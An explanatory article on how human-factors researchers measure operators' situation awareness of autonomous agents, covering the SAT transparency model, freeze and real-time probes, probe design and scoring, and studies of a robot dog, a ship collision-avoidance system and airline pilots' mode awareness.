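# Measuring what operators know about an autonomous agent's state, reasoning and next actions

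## What there is to know about an agent, and how awareness is tested

An agent is a machine or program that chooses actions and carries them out towards a goal with some independence. Examples include autopilots, military robots and software assistants that work through a task on their own. An agent's operator is the person who supervises it and can intervene. To intervene well, the operator has to know what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have developed several ways to measure that knowledge. The more objective ones ask operators factual questions during a task and compare the answers with what was true at that moment.

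The Autonomous Squad Member, for example, is a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of foot soldiers and finds its own way to a rally point. The US Army Research Laboratory has studied it in simulation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes how it decides what to do. It combines information about its surroundings, the results of its past actions, its remaining resources and what its human teammates seem to be doing. It uses this to rank aims that may compete, such as completing the mission and staying fit for later tasks. It then picks an action (move forward, go round an obstacle, seek cover) and predicts how that action will affect its resources.

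Suppose the mule suddenly turns off its route. A soldier walking behind it may see that it is heading for a wall but not know why. It could be seeking cover because it has registered the squad as under fire, or it could be avoiding a ditch that is not there. Unless the soldier knows the reason, he or she cannot tell a sensible decision from a sensor fault. A soldier who does know the reason may still mispredict the mule's next move and walk on, expecting it to catch up when it is going to stay behind the wall. The squad may then end up separated from its supplies.

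### Situation awareness and the part that concerns the agent

The usual framework for such knowledge comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. She divides situation awareness (SA), a person's current knowledge of a changing situation, into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of the situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting how they will develop in the near future. Each level builds on the one before it. For example, a soldier who has not noticed the mule turning can hardly work out why it turned.

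Situation awareness (SA) has remained in use as a concept partly because it is linked to performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from military aviation and other fields, where SA predicted performance. This count does not measure how strong the link is, and an operator with excellent SA can still make a poor decision.

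Much of a soldier's situation awareness concerns the terrain, the enemy and the rest of the squad rather than the robot. Agent awareness covers the agent's state, reasoning and projected actions. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, calls this "agent SA" and lists it alongside task and team awareness. The National Academies committee includes in it the agent's status, its present and projected performance, and the information the agent has. That last item is easy to forget. A soldier who can see a ditch may wrongly assume that the robot has detected it too.

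An operator may score well on questions about the battlefield and badly on questions about the robot, or the other way round, and a single SA score that mixes the two will hide the difference.

### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is the most widely used scheme for deciding what a display should show operators about an agent. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

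The model draws on three earlier ideas. Its overall pattern comes from Endsley's levels. Its description of what goes on inside the agent comes from the belief-desire-intention framework, a standard way of building software agents, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (states it is meant to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). The third idea is the engineer John Lee's proposal that operators should be able to see an automated system's purpose, process and performance, together with their history. An unmanned vehicle's purpose, for example, might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is how its algorithm detects them, and within what limits. Its performance might be unreliable on one kind of terrain, even though it marks threats accurately with its laser pointer.

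Chen and colleagues sorted the resulting information into three levels. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later stated which level of the operator's awareness each one is meant to support, and described how the mule's display implements them.

| SAT level | What the display provides | What it is meant to support | Examples from the robotic mule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Perception | Location, current goal, resource levels |
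| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it takes into account | Comprehension | The main motive behind its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chances of success and the uncertainty of both | Projection | Expected resource use and time to the destination |

Information about an agent's reasoning can be concrete. The 2014 design for the mule placed icons over a map of possible routes. One warned of a hazard, such as rough ground where the robot might overheat. A green eye marked ground where nothing would block the robot's view, and a blue icon with a cell tower meant the robot needed more information about signal strength.

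The two sets of levels are similar by design, but Endsley treats awareness as cumulative, while Chen and colleagues point out that transparency may not be. Their levels describe different aspects of an agent, and an operator will not always need every one. Under time pressure, it may be enough to know what the agent proposes to do and how that is likely to turn out, without seeing its reasoning. A display that omits the reasoning is therefore not defective under their model. Whether it is good enough depends on the decision the operator has to make.

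SAT's levels and Endsley's also differ in where they place the agent's next action, which matters for testing. The agent's plan belongs to SAT level 1, because the agent already has it and the display can print it. For the operator, however, what the agent will do next is a question about the future, which is Endsley's level 3. A soldier can read "next: seek cover" off the screen without projecting anything, but predicting what the mule will do if the wall turns out to be occupied requires projection. Both tasks concern the next action, but success at the first is weak evidence that the soldier could do the second.

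The 2018 paper went on to extend the model to communication in both directions, so that the agent also receives information about the human.

### What a display shows and what a person knows

SAT levels describe what a display shows, while SA levels describe what the operator knows. Displaying a reason (SAT level 2) does not guarantee that the operator comprehends it (SA level 2), since the operator may be looking elsewhere, may misread the icon, or may have read it before the reason changed. Operators can also learn the reason without the display. For example, a soldier who hears gunfire may understand at once why the mule is heading for the wall.

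Displaying one kind of information about an agent can also improve another kind of knowledge. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report an experiment in which adding projections to the mule's display improved people's comprehension of its reasoning as well as their predictions. A plausible explanation is that seeing where a plan leads helps people infer its purpose. The researchers had to question participants to find this effect, because the display's specification could not have revealed it.

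The field's vocabulary makes this distinction easy to miss. The National Academies committee quotes two definitions of transparency. The SAT definition is about an interface, while an older one equates transparency with how understandable and predictable the system is. Understandability depends on the operator as much as on the display, so under the older definition a display that confuses its operators is not transparent, however much it reveals. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, begins by separating the key terms because they are so often interchanged. It defines a transparent agent as one that discloses information and an explainable agent as one that clarifies it, and treats whether people then understand as a separate matter. It also cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of studies in explainable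 AI, the field that builds methods for making AI systems understandable, test empirically whether the explanations work on people.

The National Academies committee found that even transparency studies that test people vary widely in the types of information they include. One study may add the agent's reasons to a screen and another its confidence, and both will report on the effects of transparency. Readers have to check what each display contained before comparing the results.

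### How researchers test awareness

Situation awareness cannot be observed directly, so every method infers it from what an operator does or reports, and there is no agreed standard for measuring it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) notes that military test programmes commonly require a system to maintain or improve situation awareness but have no single method or metric for it, so the quality of measurement varies between programmes.

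The most direct tests of knowledge use probes. A probe is a factual question that the researcher asks the operator during the task or just after it. The researcher scores the answer against a record of what was true at that moment, which in a simulation comes from the software's log. For the mule, a perception probe might ask how much battery charge remains. A comprehension probe could ask which consideration weighed most in its last change of route, and a projection probe could ask whether it will reach the rally point before the squad. The two main probe formats differ in what the operator can see and do while answering.

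- With a **freeze probe**, the researcher pauses the task and hides the display, so that the operator has to answer from memory. The standard version is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which a simulation stops at moments the operator cannot predict and the operator answers a set of questions before it resumes.
- With a **real-time probe**, the task continues and the display stays visible. In SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the operator signals readiness for a question and then answers it. The time taken to answer counts along with correctness, on the reasoning that a well-informed operator either knows the fact or knows where to find it.

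Each probe format has known weaknesses.

A **self-rating** asks operators how aware they think they were. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, has them rate the demands of the situation (D), the attention they had available for it (S, for supply) and their understanding of it (U). The combined score is U − (D − S). Self-ratings are popular largely because they are easy to collect and need no answer key. But people cannot report what they do not know they have missed. A soldier who is wrongly sure that the mule is avoiding a ditch will give a high rating, just as a soldier who is right about the gunfire will. A rating taken at the end also tends to reflect how well the task went.

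### Workload, mental models and trust

Studies of agent displays usually measure other things besides awareness, such as **workload**, the mental effort a task demands. The common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Workload matters in these studies because more information on a screen means more to read. Chen and colleagues therefore expected workload to rise with transparency, though they thought a display could offset part of the increase by calculating projections that operators would otherwise have to work out themselves. Verhagen sums up later research as showing that more transparent and explainable agents often improve situation awareness, trust and performance, but can increase workload.

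A **mental model** is a person's lasting idea of how an agent works. "It prefers cover to speed when there is shooting" is part of a mental model of the mule, while "it is heading for the wall" is awareness of what it is doing now. A good mental model helps a soldier interpret the mule's turn but doesn't guarantee that the soldier will notice it. According to the National Academies committee, live displays support awareness, while explanations of past decisions mostly improve the mental model for next time, since people in fast-moving operations rarely have time to study them. Whether operators can rely on live displays is disputed. One argument for the displays is that agents that learn will change until their operators' mental models no longer fit them. The committee also records the opposing argument that operators in combat are too busy to evaluate an agent at all, so their understanding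 has to come from training, briefings and debriefings.

**Trust** is an attitude towards the agent, and researchers often measure it with rating scales. Chen and colleagues want displays to produce calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's actual reliability. They explicitly reject treating a higher rating as a success for the display. They do not expect trust to increase with transparency, because if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people who understand the display should trust the agent less. Transparency can also raise trust for good reasons. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, showing where a less reliable agent is uncertain can increase trust in it, because operators learn that the agent can recognise its own limits.

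Operators' actions also show their calibration. Chen and colleagues classify decisions by whether the agent was right and how the operator responded. They use terms from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise.

| Agent's proposal | Operator's response | Type of use | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Proper use | Hit |
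| Correct | Overrides | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides, with a correct change | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |

They add a case in which the agent is wrong and the operator overrides it with another mistake, and count it simply as an error.

Decisions of this kind matter more in the field than answers to probes, but they are poor evidence of what an operator knows. Suppose the mule proposes ten routes and eight are sound. A soldier who accepts every route without looking at the display makes eight correct decisions, the same number as an attentive soldier who spots both bad routes but wrongly rejects two good ones. Counting false alarms and misses separately shows that the two soldiers behave differently, and probes about the routes can then establish what each knew when deciding.

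## Choosing what to ask and writing the probes

An agent's log may hold thousands of facts, but a pause in a simulation leaves time for perhaps a dozen questions. It is better to start from the decisions the operator has to make and ask about the facts those decisions depend on, because questions about the facts that are easiest to look up will mostly test whether operators can remember numbers.

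### From decisions to information requirements

An agent's supervisor can usually intervene, approve what it proposes, or wait. For example, a supervisor in a control centre on shore might be monitoring an autonomous ship as its collision-avoidance system responds to a vessel approaching head-on. Before approving a turn, the supervisor needs to know which way the system proposes to turn and which vessel the turn is meant to avoid. To decide whether to intervene, they need to know whether the system has detected everything that matters and how long remains before it acts. To wait safely, they need to know what the system will do next and what would change its plan. Probes could ask about any of these things, but the ship's fuel level would be a candidate only if it would change one of the decisions.

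Goal-directed task analysis is the usual way to decide thoroughly what to ask. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes starting with the goals an operator must accomplish, then identifying the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. Because the analyst starts with goals rather than an existing screen, the analysis can reveal needs that no current display meets. Researchers have adapted the method to medicine, firefighting and maritime work, according to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025). For example, Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) applied it to ship docking in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*.

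Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the ship classification company DNV, used it with colleagues to work out what people need to know about a system that avoids collisions on its own. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed navigators at work on board, interviewed 11 of them and drew on the international collision regulations. The analysis covered two jobs, controlling a ship conventionally and supervising a system that controls it (van de Merwe, 2023, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*). Both jobs require knowledge of the traffic, but a supervisor also needs to know how the system interpreted that traffic and reached its decision.

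The resulting list of requirements did not settle how much a screen should show at once, and showing everything would probably overload the supervisor. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), therefore sorted the requirements by the stage of the system's processing they belong to. They then built up the display in layers, beginning at the end of the process:

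- The first layer shows decisions and planned actions, since a supervisor will want to know whether the system can avoid the collision before asking how it arrived at its plan. In their example, the radar screen shows that the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and intends to give way. It also plots the ship's track for the next three manoeuvring steps, each of six minutes.
- The second layer adds the system's analysis. It marks the vessel on a collision course in red and another vessel that matters during the manoeuvre in orange, and it shows where the ship has room to move.
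- The third layer adds the input: every vessel the system has detected, how it has classified each one, and the state of its sensors.

Requirements in this form are easy to turn into probes. If supervisors need to know which vessel the system rates as most dangerous, the probe is that question.

A full analysis yields far more requirements than any study can test, so researchers have to choose among them. *When is more actually better* (2025), a paper on drivers' situation awareness by De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues, observes that published studies often don't explain this choice. Two studies of the same task may then use different questions for no stated reason, which makes their scores hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the whole list of requirements and noting which ones became probes and why they dropped the rest.

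### Four tests for a probe

A usable probe is about the agent, matters to a decision, has one correct answer when it is asked, and cannot be answered from general knowledge. The examples below use the ship's collision-avoidance system.

| Knowledge | Good probe | Bad probe | What is wrong with the bad probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | What is the system doing now: holding its course, turning to port, turning to starboard or slowing down? | How fast is the nearest vessel moving? | It concerns the traffic, not the agent |
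| Reasoning | Which of the vessels on this plain map does the system rate as the greatest collision risk? | Why is the system turning to starboard in this head-on meeting? | The collision regulations prescribe that turn, so any navigator can answer |
| Projection | If the vessel ahead turned to port now, would the system turn further, slow down or keep to its plan? | Will the system need help later in the voyage? | It has no correct answer yet |

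Projection probes are especially likely to ask about something other than the agent, because a question about the future easily becomes a question about the world. One experiment with aviators, described later, measured projection with a question that did not concern the agent. Wording can help prevent this. When van de Merwe and colleagues tried out their displays, they asked navigators how the system would solve each conflict, not how the navigators themselves would solve it. A probe should likewise ask what the system will do rather than what the ship ought to do.

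A question about the agent is useless if the answer affects no decision, as with the label the system has assigned to a distant vessel. Researchers sometimes ask irrelevant questions on purpose, so that participants cannot work out what the study is about. De Zwart and colleagues mention a driving study in which researchers asked about the colour of a pedestrian's coat and analysed such questions separately. They argue that such questions should be left out of any analysis that relates awareness to safe driving.

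The log gives the correct answer to the state probe in the table. For the projection probe, the researcher has to copy the simulation at the pause, turn the other vessel, and run the copy forward. If the agent's choices involve chance, the researcher needs several runs and should drop any probe whose answer varies between them. Where the answer depends on expert judgement, experts should agree on it before the study begins. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked two licensed navigators to state whether there was a risk of collision in each traffic situation, what type of collision it would be, and whether the ship had to give way. Where the navigators' reading differed from the intended one, they discussed the difference and revised the material. Answer keys for language-model agents raise harder problems, which a later section covers.

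Researchers can't easily tell from reading a probe whether people could answer it from general knowledge. A well-designed collision-avoidance system usually does what a competent navigator would do, so someone who understands the traffic can often predict the system's actions without looking at it. An experienced navigator may be able to answer even the good reasoning probe in the table by identifying the most dangerous vessel unaided. One remedy is to include moments when the system's picture of the traffic is wrong, for example because it has missed a small boat. Another is to pilot the probe with experienced people who can see the traffic but not the system's display. If they answer better than chance, the probe partly measures seamanship.

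### When to pause and what to hide

In the usual SAGAT procedure, a computer picks at random when to pause the task. It schedules no pauses in the first three to five minutes, so that operators can form a picture of the situation, and keeps pauses at least a minute apart. Each pause lasts up to about two minutes. Participants practise beforehand, and during the study they give their best guess when unsure.

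Pauses may disturb the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a study of explanations from an AI teammate, describes the technique as highly intrusive. Some evidence suggests that performance suffers little. In a simulated air-combat experiment, six former military pilots had similar kills and losses whether they had a pause, only expected one, or expected none, but six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect. A researcher who also wants to measure performance can leave half the runs uninterrupted and compare the two halves.

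Random pauses stop participants from preparing, but they seldom catch a rare event. If a dangerous encounter lasts 30 seconds in a 15-minute run, a single random pause has about a 3% chance of falling within it, and three pauses have about 10%. Pausing at fixed moments guarantees that the researcher tests the encounter, but participants who complete several runs may learn when to expect a question. A workable compromise is to fix some pauses at critical events, vary those events between runs, and spread other pauses through quiet periods.

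The choice of when to pause can change which display scores best. De Zwart and colleagues describe a driving study of three interfaces in which the one that performed best in hazardous scenarios performed worst in critical ones, such as emergency braking. If all the pauses had fallen in one type of scenario, the researchers would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

With a physical robot, the researcher has to hide both the robot and the display during a pause. The questions should also cover more than the agent. Participants who learn that every question is about the robot will watch it more, and their scores may improve only because they have shifted attention from other things. Drawing each set at random from a larger pool, including some questions about the surroundings, makes this less likely.

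### A robot dog seen through glasses or on a phone

Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, ran a study of this kind with pauses at fixed moments. It tested whether augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view, make people more aware of a robot than a phone does. Thirty participants, 15 with each interface, moved through a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. A four-legged robot explored ahead of them and marked the tables where they had to stop and solve a word puzzle. Both interfaces showed the robot's position, its scanning progress and its planned path for the next 4.5 metres. The glasses displayed these in place in the room as well as on a small map, while the phone had only a map.

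Each participant did the task once, with three pauses. The first came when a remote-controlled car crossed the participant's path as the robot approached. The second came when the robot was in the other half of the room and the participant was facing an overhead obstacle. The third came after a stranger had walked in, when the robot was close by. At each pause, the researchers stopped the robot and turned the headset display white so that participants could see neither the room nor the interface. The phone group wore the same headset, which kept the questioning conditions equal. Everyone then answered six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. Each set of three had one question for each level of situation awareness.

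A researcher steered the robot along a set route on a set schedule, so it was in the planned place at every pause and the answer key was simple. This setup works for comparing displays, but it meant that the robot made no decisions of its own for participants to understand.

The clearest difference was in perception of the robot. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses did not reliably improve comprehension or projection of the robot's behaviour, or awareness of the surroundings at any level. Where people looked may explain these results. Eye tracking showed that people with glasses spent 35% of their fixation time on the map, compared with 65% for people with phones, but they spent most of the time this freed looking at the graphics laid over the room. Both groups spent about 30% of their fixation time on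 the physical surroundings.

The perception result is only suggestive. Just one of the three questions about perceiving the robot showed a significant difference. A chi-square test gave p = 0.02, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives 0.05 on the same counts. A statistical model of all the answers together did show an advantage for the glasses in perceiving the robot (p = 0.028). Qu and colleagues concede that the second pause's question, whether the robot was in the other half of the room, was rather easy, and note that at the third pause people could hear where the robot was. Someone who locates a robot by its sound is aware of it, but such answers cannot show which display is better.

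The wording of the other questions limits what the study can show about agent awareness. For comprehension, participants answered questions about whether the robot was getting closer, whether it or they were nearer the next table, and whether it was heading for an area with active task markers. These questions required inferences about position and movement, but not about why the robot had chosen its route, so the lack of a gain in comprehension leaves open whether the glasses would help people understand an agent's reasons. Participants also got the same projection question, about which part of the room the robot would go to next, at the second and third pauses, so they had good reason to watch for the answer after the second.

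### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the proportion of probes answered correctly, with unanswered ones counted as wrong. An exact match is usually too strict for numbers, so researchers set a tolerance band and accept, for example, any airspeed within 10 miles an hour of the true one. The band should include only errors too small to change the supervisor's decision. If an error of 10 degrees in a ship's heading would not change what the supervisor does, an answer within 10 degrees is good enough.

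Partial credit suits answers that can be nearly right. If a probe asks which of eight compass sectors the robot is in, a researcher might award one point for the correct sector and half a point for either neighbour. Like tolerance bands, these rules have to be set before anyone looks at the data, or the researcher could adjust them to favour a particular display.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a person knows the answers to a proportion k of the probes and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time, the expected proportion correct is

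p = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

With four options per question, the chance score c is 0.25, so a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60 after correcting for guessing. With two options, c is 0.50 and the same raw score becomes 0.40.

If every probe has the same number of options, the correction doesn't change the ranking of displays, because it rescales all the scores alike. It matters when the number of options varies. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, participants answered three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness, with two to four options each. If one level had more two-option questions, guessing alone would give it a higher raw score. In Qu and colleagues' study, all three comprehension questions about the robot allow only two answers as worded, but only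 one of the three perception questions does. Participants still scored lower on comprehension, so the raw scores probably understate the gap.

Probes scored with tolerance bands or partial credit also have chance rates. A random guess at a compass bearing has a one-in-six chance of landing within 30 degrees of the truth. In the eight-sector example, a random answer earns the full point one time in eight and half a point two times in eight, so guessing earns 0.25 points on average, twice what it would earn without partial credit.

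The formula assumes that people who do not know the answer choose evenly among the options, but often they do not. Some can rule out an option or two, which makes their corrected scores too high. Others hold a false belief and confidently pick the same wrong answer, so their scores can fall below chance and their corrected scores below zero. Negative values should stay in the group average, because replacing them with zero inflates it. Reporting which wrong answers people chose is also useful. If most participants name the same wrong vessel as the system's main concern, the display is probably misleading them rather than just failing to inform them.

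Yes-or-no probes need a further check because some people favor one answer. A cautious operator who is asked whether the system has changed its plan in the past minute may always say yes, and will be right whenever it has. In the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, a set of probes for nuclear plants, operators answer questions about trends in plant readings, and their answers are sorted into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. These counts are used to calculate how well operators can tell a real change from none, separately from their general readiness to report one.

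Even a corrected score has no built-in pass mark. De Zwart and colleagues point out that studies typically compare conditions, which shows where awareness is higher but not whether it is high enough to be safe. Supervisors who knew 60% of what a study asked might still be unable to take charge of the ship safely.

### Keeping the levels apart

Suppose a study tests two displays for the ship's supervisor, with equal numbers of probes on state, reasoning and projection. The corrected scores might be:

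| Display | State | Reasoning | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The totals are identical, but supervisors using display A nearly always know what the system is doing and rarely know what it will do next, so they have a poor basis for deciding to wait. Display B would support that decision better, though its users more often lose track of the current manoeuvre.

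A total also hides how much each level contributes. If a study has six questions about state, two about reasoning and one about projection, two-thirds of the total reflects state. A display that improves only people's knowledge of the current manoeuvre would then appear to improve awareness in general. Researchers could instead weight the questions by importance, which de Zwart and colleagues discuss for driving, but they would need a defensible way to set the weights.

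Endsley has argued that researchers should analyse each question separately, or at least each level, because a single combined score is less sensitive to real differences. In the robot study, for example, the advantage of the glasses in perceiving the robot shrank significantly at the projection level, and the estimates suggest it may have reversed. Averaging the levels would have hidden much of the effect, and adding the questions about the surroundings would have diluted it further.

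Separate scores have two drawbacks. Someone who answers three questions on a level can score only 0, 1, 2 or 3, so individual results are coarse, and testing many questions one by one makes chance differences more likely. Researchers can limit both problems by putting more probes on the level that matters most to the operator's decision and naming that level's score as the main outcome before collecting data.

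## Testing whether pilots know what mode the automation is in

Much of the early research on how supervisors lose track of automation took place in airline cockpits. An airliner's flight management system can control the aircraft for nearly the whole flight. Pilots instruct it by typing a route into a computer or by dialling targets, such as an altitude, on a control panel. How the system pursues a target depends on its mode, the set of control rules it is following. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Short labels on the flight displays show pilots which modes are active.

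### Mode errors and automation surprises

A pilot makes a mode error by acting in a way that suits one mode while the automation is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an aircraft on which pilots use one display to set either vertical speed or flight path angle. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees look almost the same on that display. At an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 2.5-degree path descends about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who wants that angle but enters it in vertical speed mode will therefore descend about four times as fast as intended.

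Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when someone presses a key. A flight management system also changes mode without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to leave its safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot in vertical speed mode can request a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves the permitted range. The system then switches to level change mode, which may sharply alter the rate of climb.

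Pilots find such changes hard to track because no action of their own reminds them to check. To anticipate one, they must know the rule that triggers it and notice that its conditions are about to be met, using information that may be spread over several displays. Highlighting the new label only partly solves the problem. In Boeing research reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's article, pilots missed 30 to 40% of highlighted mode changes.

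An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide: the system acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. They notice, for instance, that the aircraft has flown through its target altitude without levelling off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

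Mode awareness is knowing which mode the system is in and how it will behave in that mode. The paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, or having difficulty understanding what the system is doing or predicting what it will do next. These three sources correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, so a test in which pilots only name the mode covers just the first level.

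### What pilots report

Surveys can collect reports of surprises from far more flights than a laboratory could simulate. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. They supplied 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode.

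The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the system calculates its own descent path. Pilots could not picture the path, so they could not always tell why the aircraft behaved as it did. In one case, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but they did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft later reached the displayed starting point of its descent, it stayed level. While the crew were working out why, their airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots.

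Of the 19 pilots who had flown other aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits, 11% agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand, compared with 54% of the 104 pilots without such experience.

These reports show what kinds of surprise occur but give no reliable rate. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also did not know how many mode changes had caused no trouble. Later surveys have asked pilots directly how often they experience such problems. In Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, summarised in Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, pilots reported an average of two episodes of mode confusion a year. These figures rely on memory and leave out every mode change that a pilot missed without consequences.

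Pilots may not know about the gaps in their own understanding. When Sarter and Woods tested pilots in a simulator, they found more problems, and more serious ones, than their survey had suggested. One comment from the debriefings was "I never knew that I did not know this." Reports of surprises are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much pilots know, and Sarter and Woods used the reports from their survey to design the simulator flight.

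### Staging a mode change without announcing it

In a simulator, researchers can change the mode themselves and see whether the pilot reacts. They know exactly when the change happened and do not have to ask questions that might draw the pilot's attention to it.

In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) staged the confusion between vertical speed and flight path angle. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches by commanding a flight path angle. They could monitor the approach on ordinary instruments and on a head-up display, which puts flight data in the pilot's forward view. During one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended rapidly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the rapid descent before the aircraft had strayed significantly.

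With only 12 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 52% to 98%. The result is good evidence that pilots can easily miss this error, but it does not show how often they would make it, because the experimenter selected the wrong mode for them. The test is hard because pilots who have just commanded a mode have good reason to believe it is active. It is still realistic, because someone who has made a mode error normally holds the same belief.

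Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around the problems from their survey. Twenty airline pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown glass-cockpit aircraft in service, for an average of 1,011 hours, and six were finishing their training to fly one. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded each participant's actions on a sheet listing the possible courses of events.

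In one event, the aircraft was on its final descent, following the glideslope, a radio signal that marks the correct path to the runway. At about 3,000 feet, the researchers made the signal fail. The glideslope indicator and the bars that guide the pilot's steering disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at directly, but some pilots still took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. The researchers did not time these delays, so the typical delay is unknown.

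Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault. The event exposed this problem, but a probe would have hidden it, because a pilot who is asked whether the glideslope signal is still valid will look for the indicator, find it missing and give the right answer.

Pilots also had problems with routine tasks. Three of the six pilots in training and five of the 14 experienced pilots engaged the automatic approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the six trainees and two of the experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would pursue it, wrongly assuming that the system was already doing so.

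A staged event measures awareness only if pilots who notice it would behave differently from those who don't. If the correct response to a mode change is to carry on as before, a pilot's behavior won't show whether they noticed it. Even when the change requires action, a pilot may notice it and decide to wait, or may respond correctly out of habit. Sarter and Woods acknowledge that the method assumes a direct link between awareness and performance, and they suggest debriefing pilots to find out why they did or did not act.

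The same researchers later surveyed pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation follows a different design philosophy, and ran a full-mission simulation of that aircraft. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, so the earlier results were not specific to one Boeing model.

### Asking pilots during the flight

Much of the 737 experiment relied on questions that the researchers asked in quiet phases without stopping the simulator, so the format was close to a real-time probe. Some questions were about hypothetical events, and the study's most striking result came from one about an aborted takeoff.

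On the 737-300, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to takeoff power as the aircraft accelerates. Below 64 knots, it will push the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to stop has to disconnect it. Above that speed, it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the levers, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. Three of the 16 could explain in the debriefing how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, but had not applied that knowledge when asked how to abort.

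The researchers also asked pilots to predict which labels would appear during the takeoff run. Five named both of the important ones, 12 named one and three named neither. Only five pilots could give the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available. Seven knew no way to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing path, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. Air traffic control might order such a change to avoid a collision, leaving the pilot no time to try the wrong method first.

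Questions like these can test understanding and prediction, which are hard to infer from behaviour. But some mainly test a pilot's mental model. For example, a pilot who has forgotten the go-around altitude may still notice the new label immediately.

A more basic problem is that asking about a topic prompts the pilot to think about it. Sarter and Woods raise this objection to SAGAT, the standard freeze-probe technique, writing that prompting a pilot "is itself a kind of retrieval cue and relevance marker". The answer shows what the pilot can recall when told that a topic matters, but not whether he or she would have thought of it unaided. Questions asked with the displays visible have a further weakness, because a pilot who has missed a mode change can read the new label before answering.

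When a researcher's question hints that a mode change is coming, wrong answers are more informative than right ones. Pilots who cannot predict the next mode even with the hint are unlikely to do better without it, whereas those who answer correctly may have been aware all along or only after the hint.

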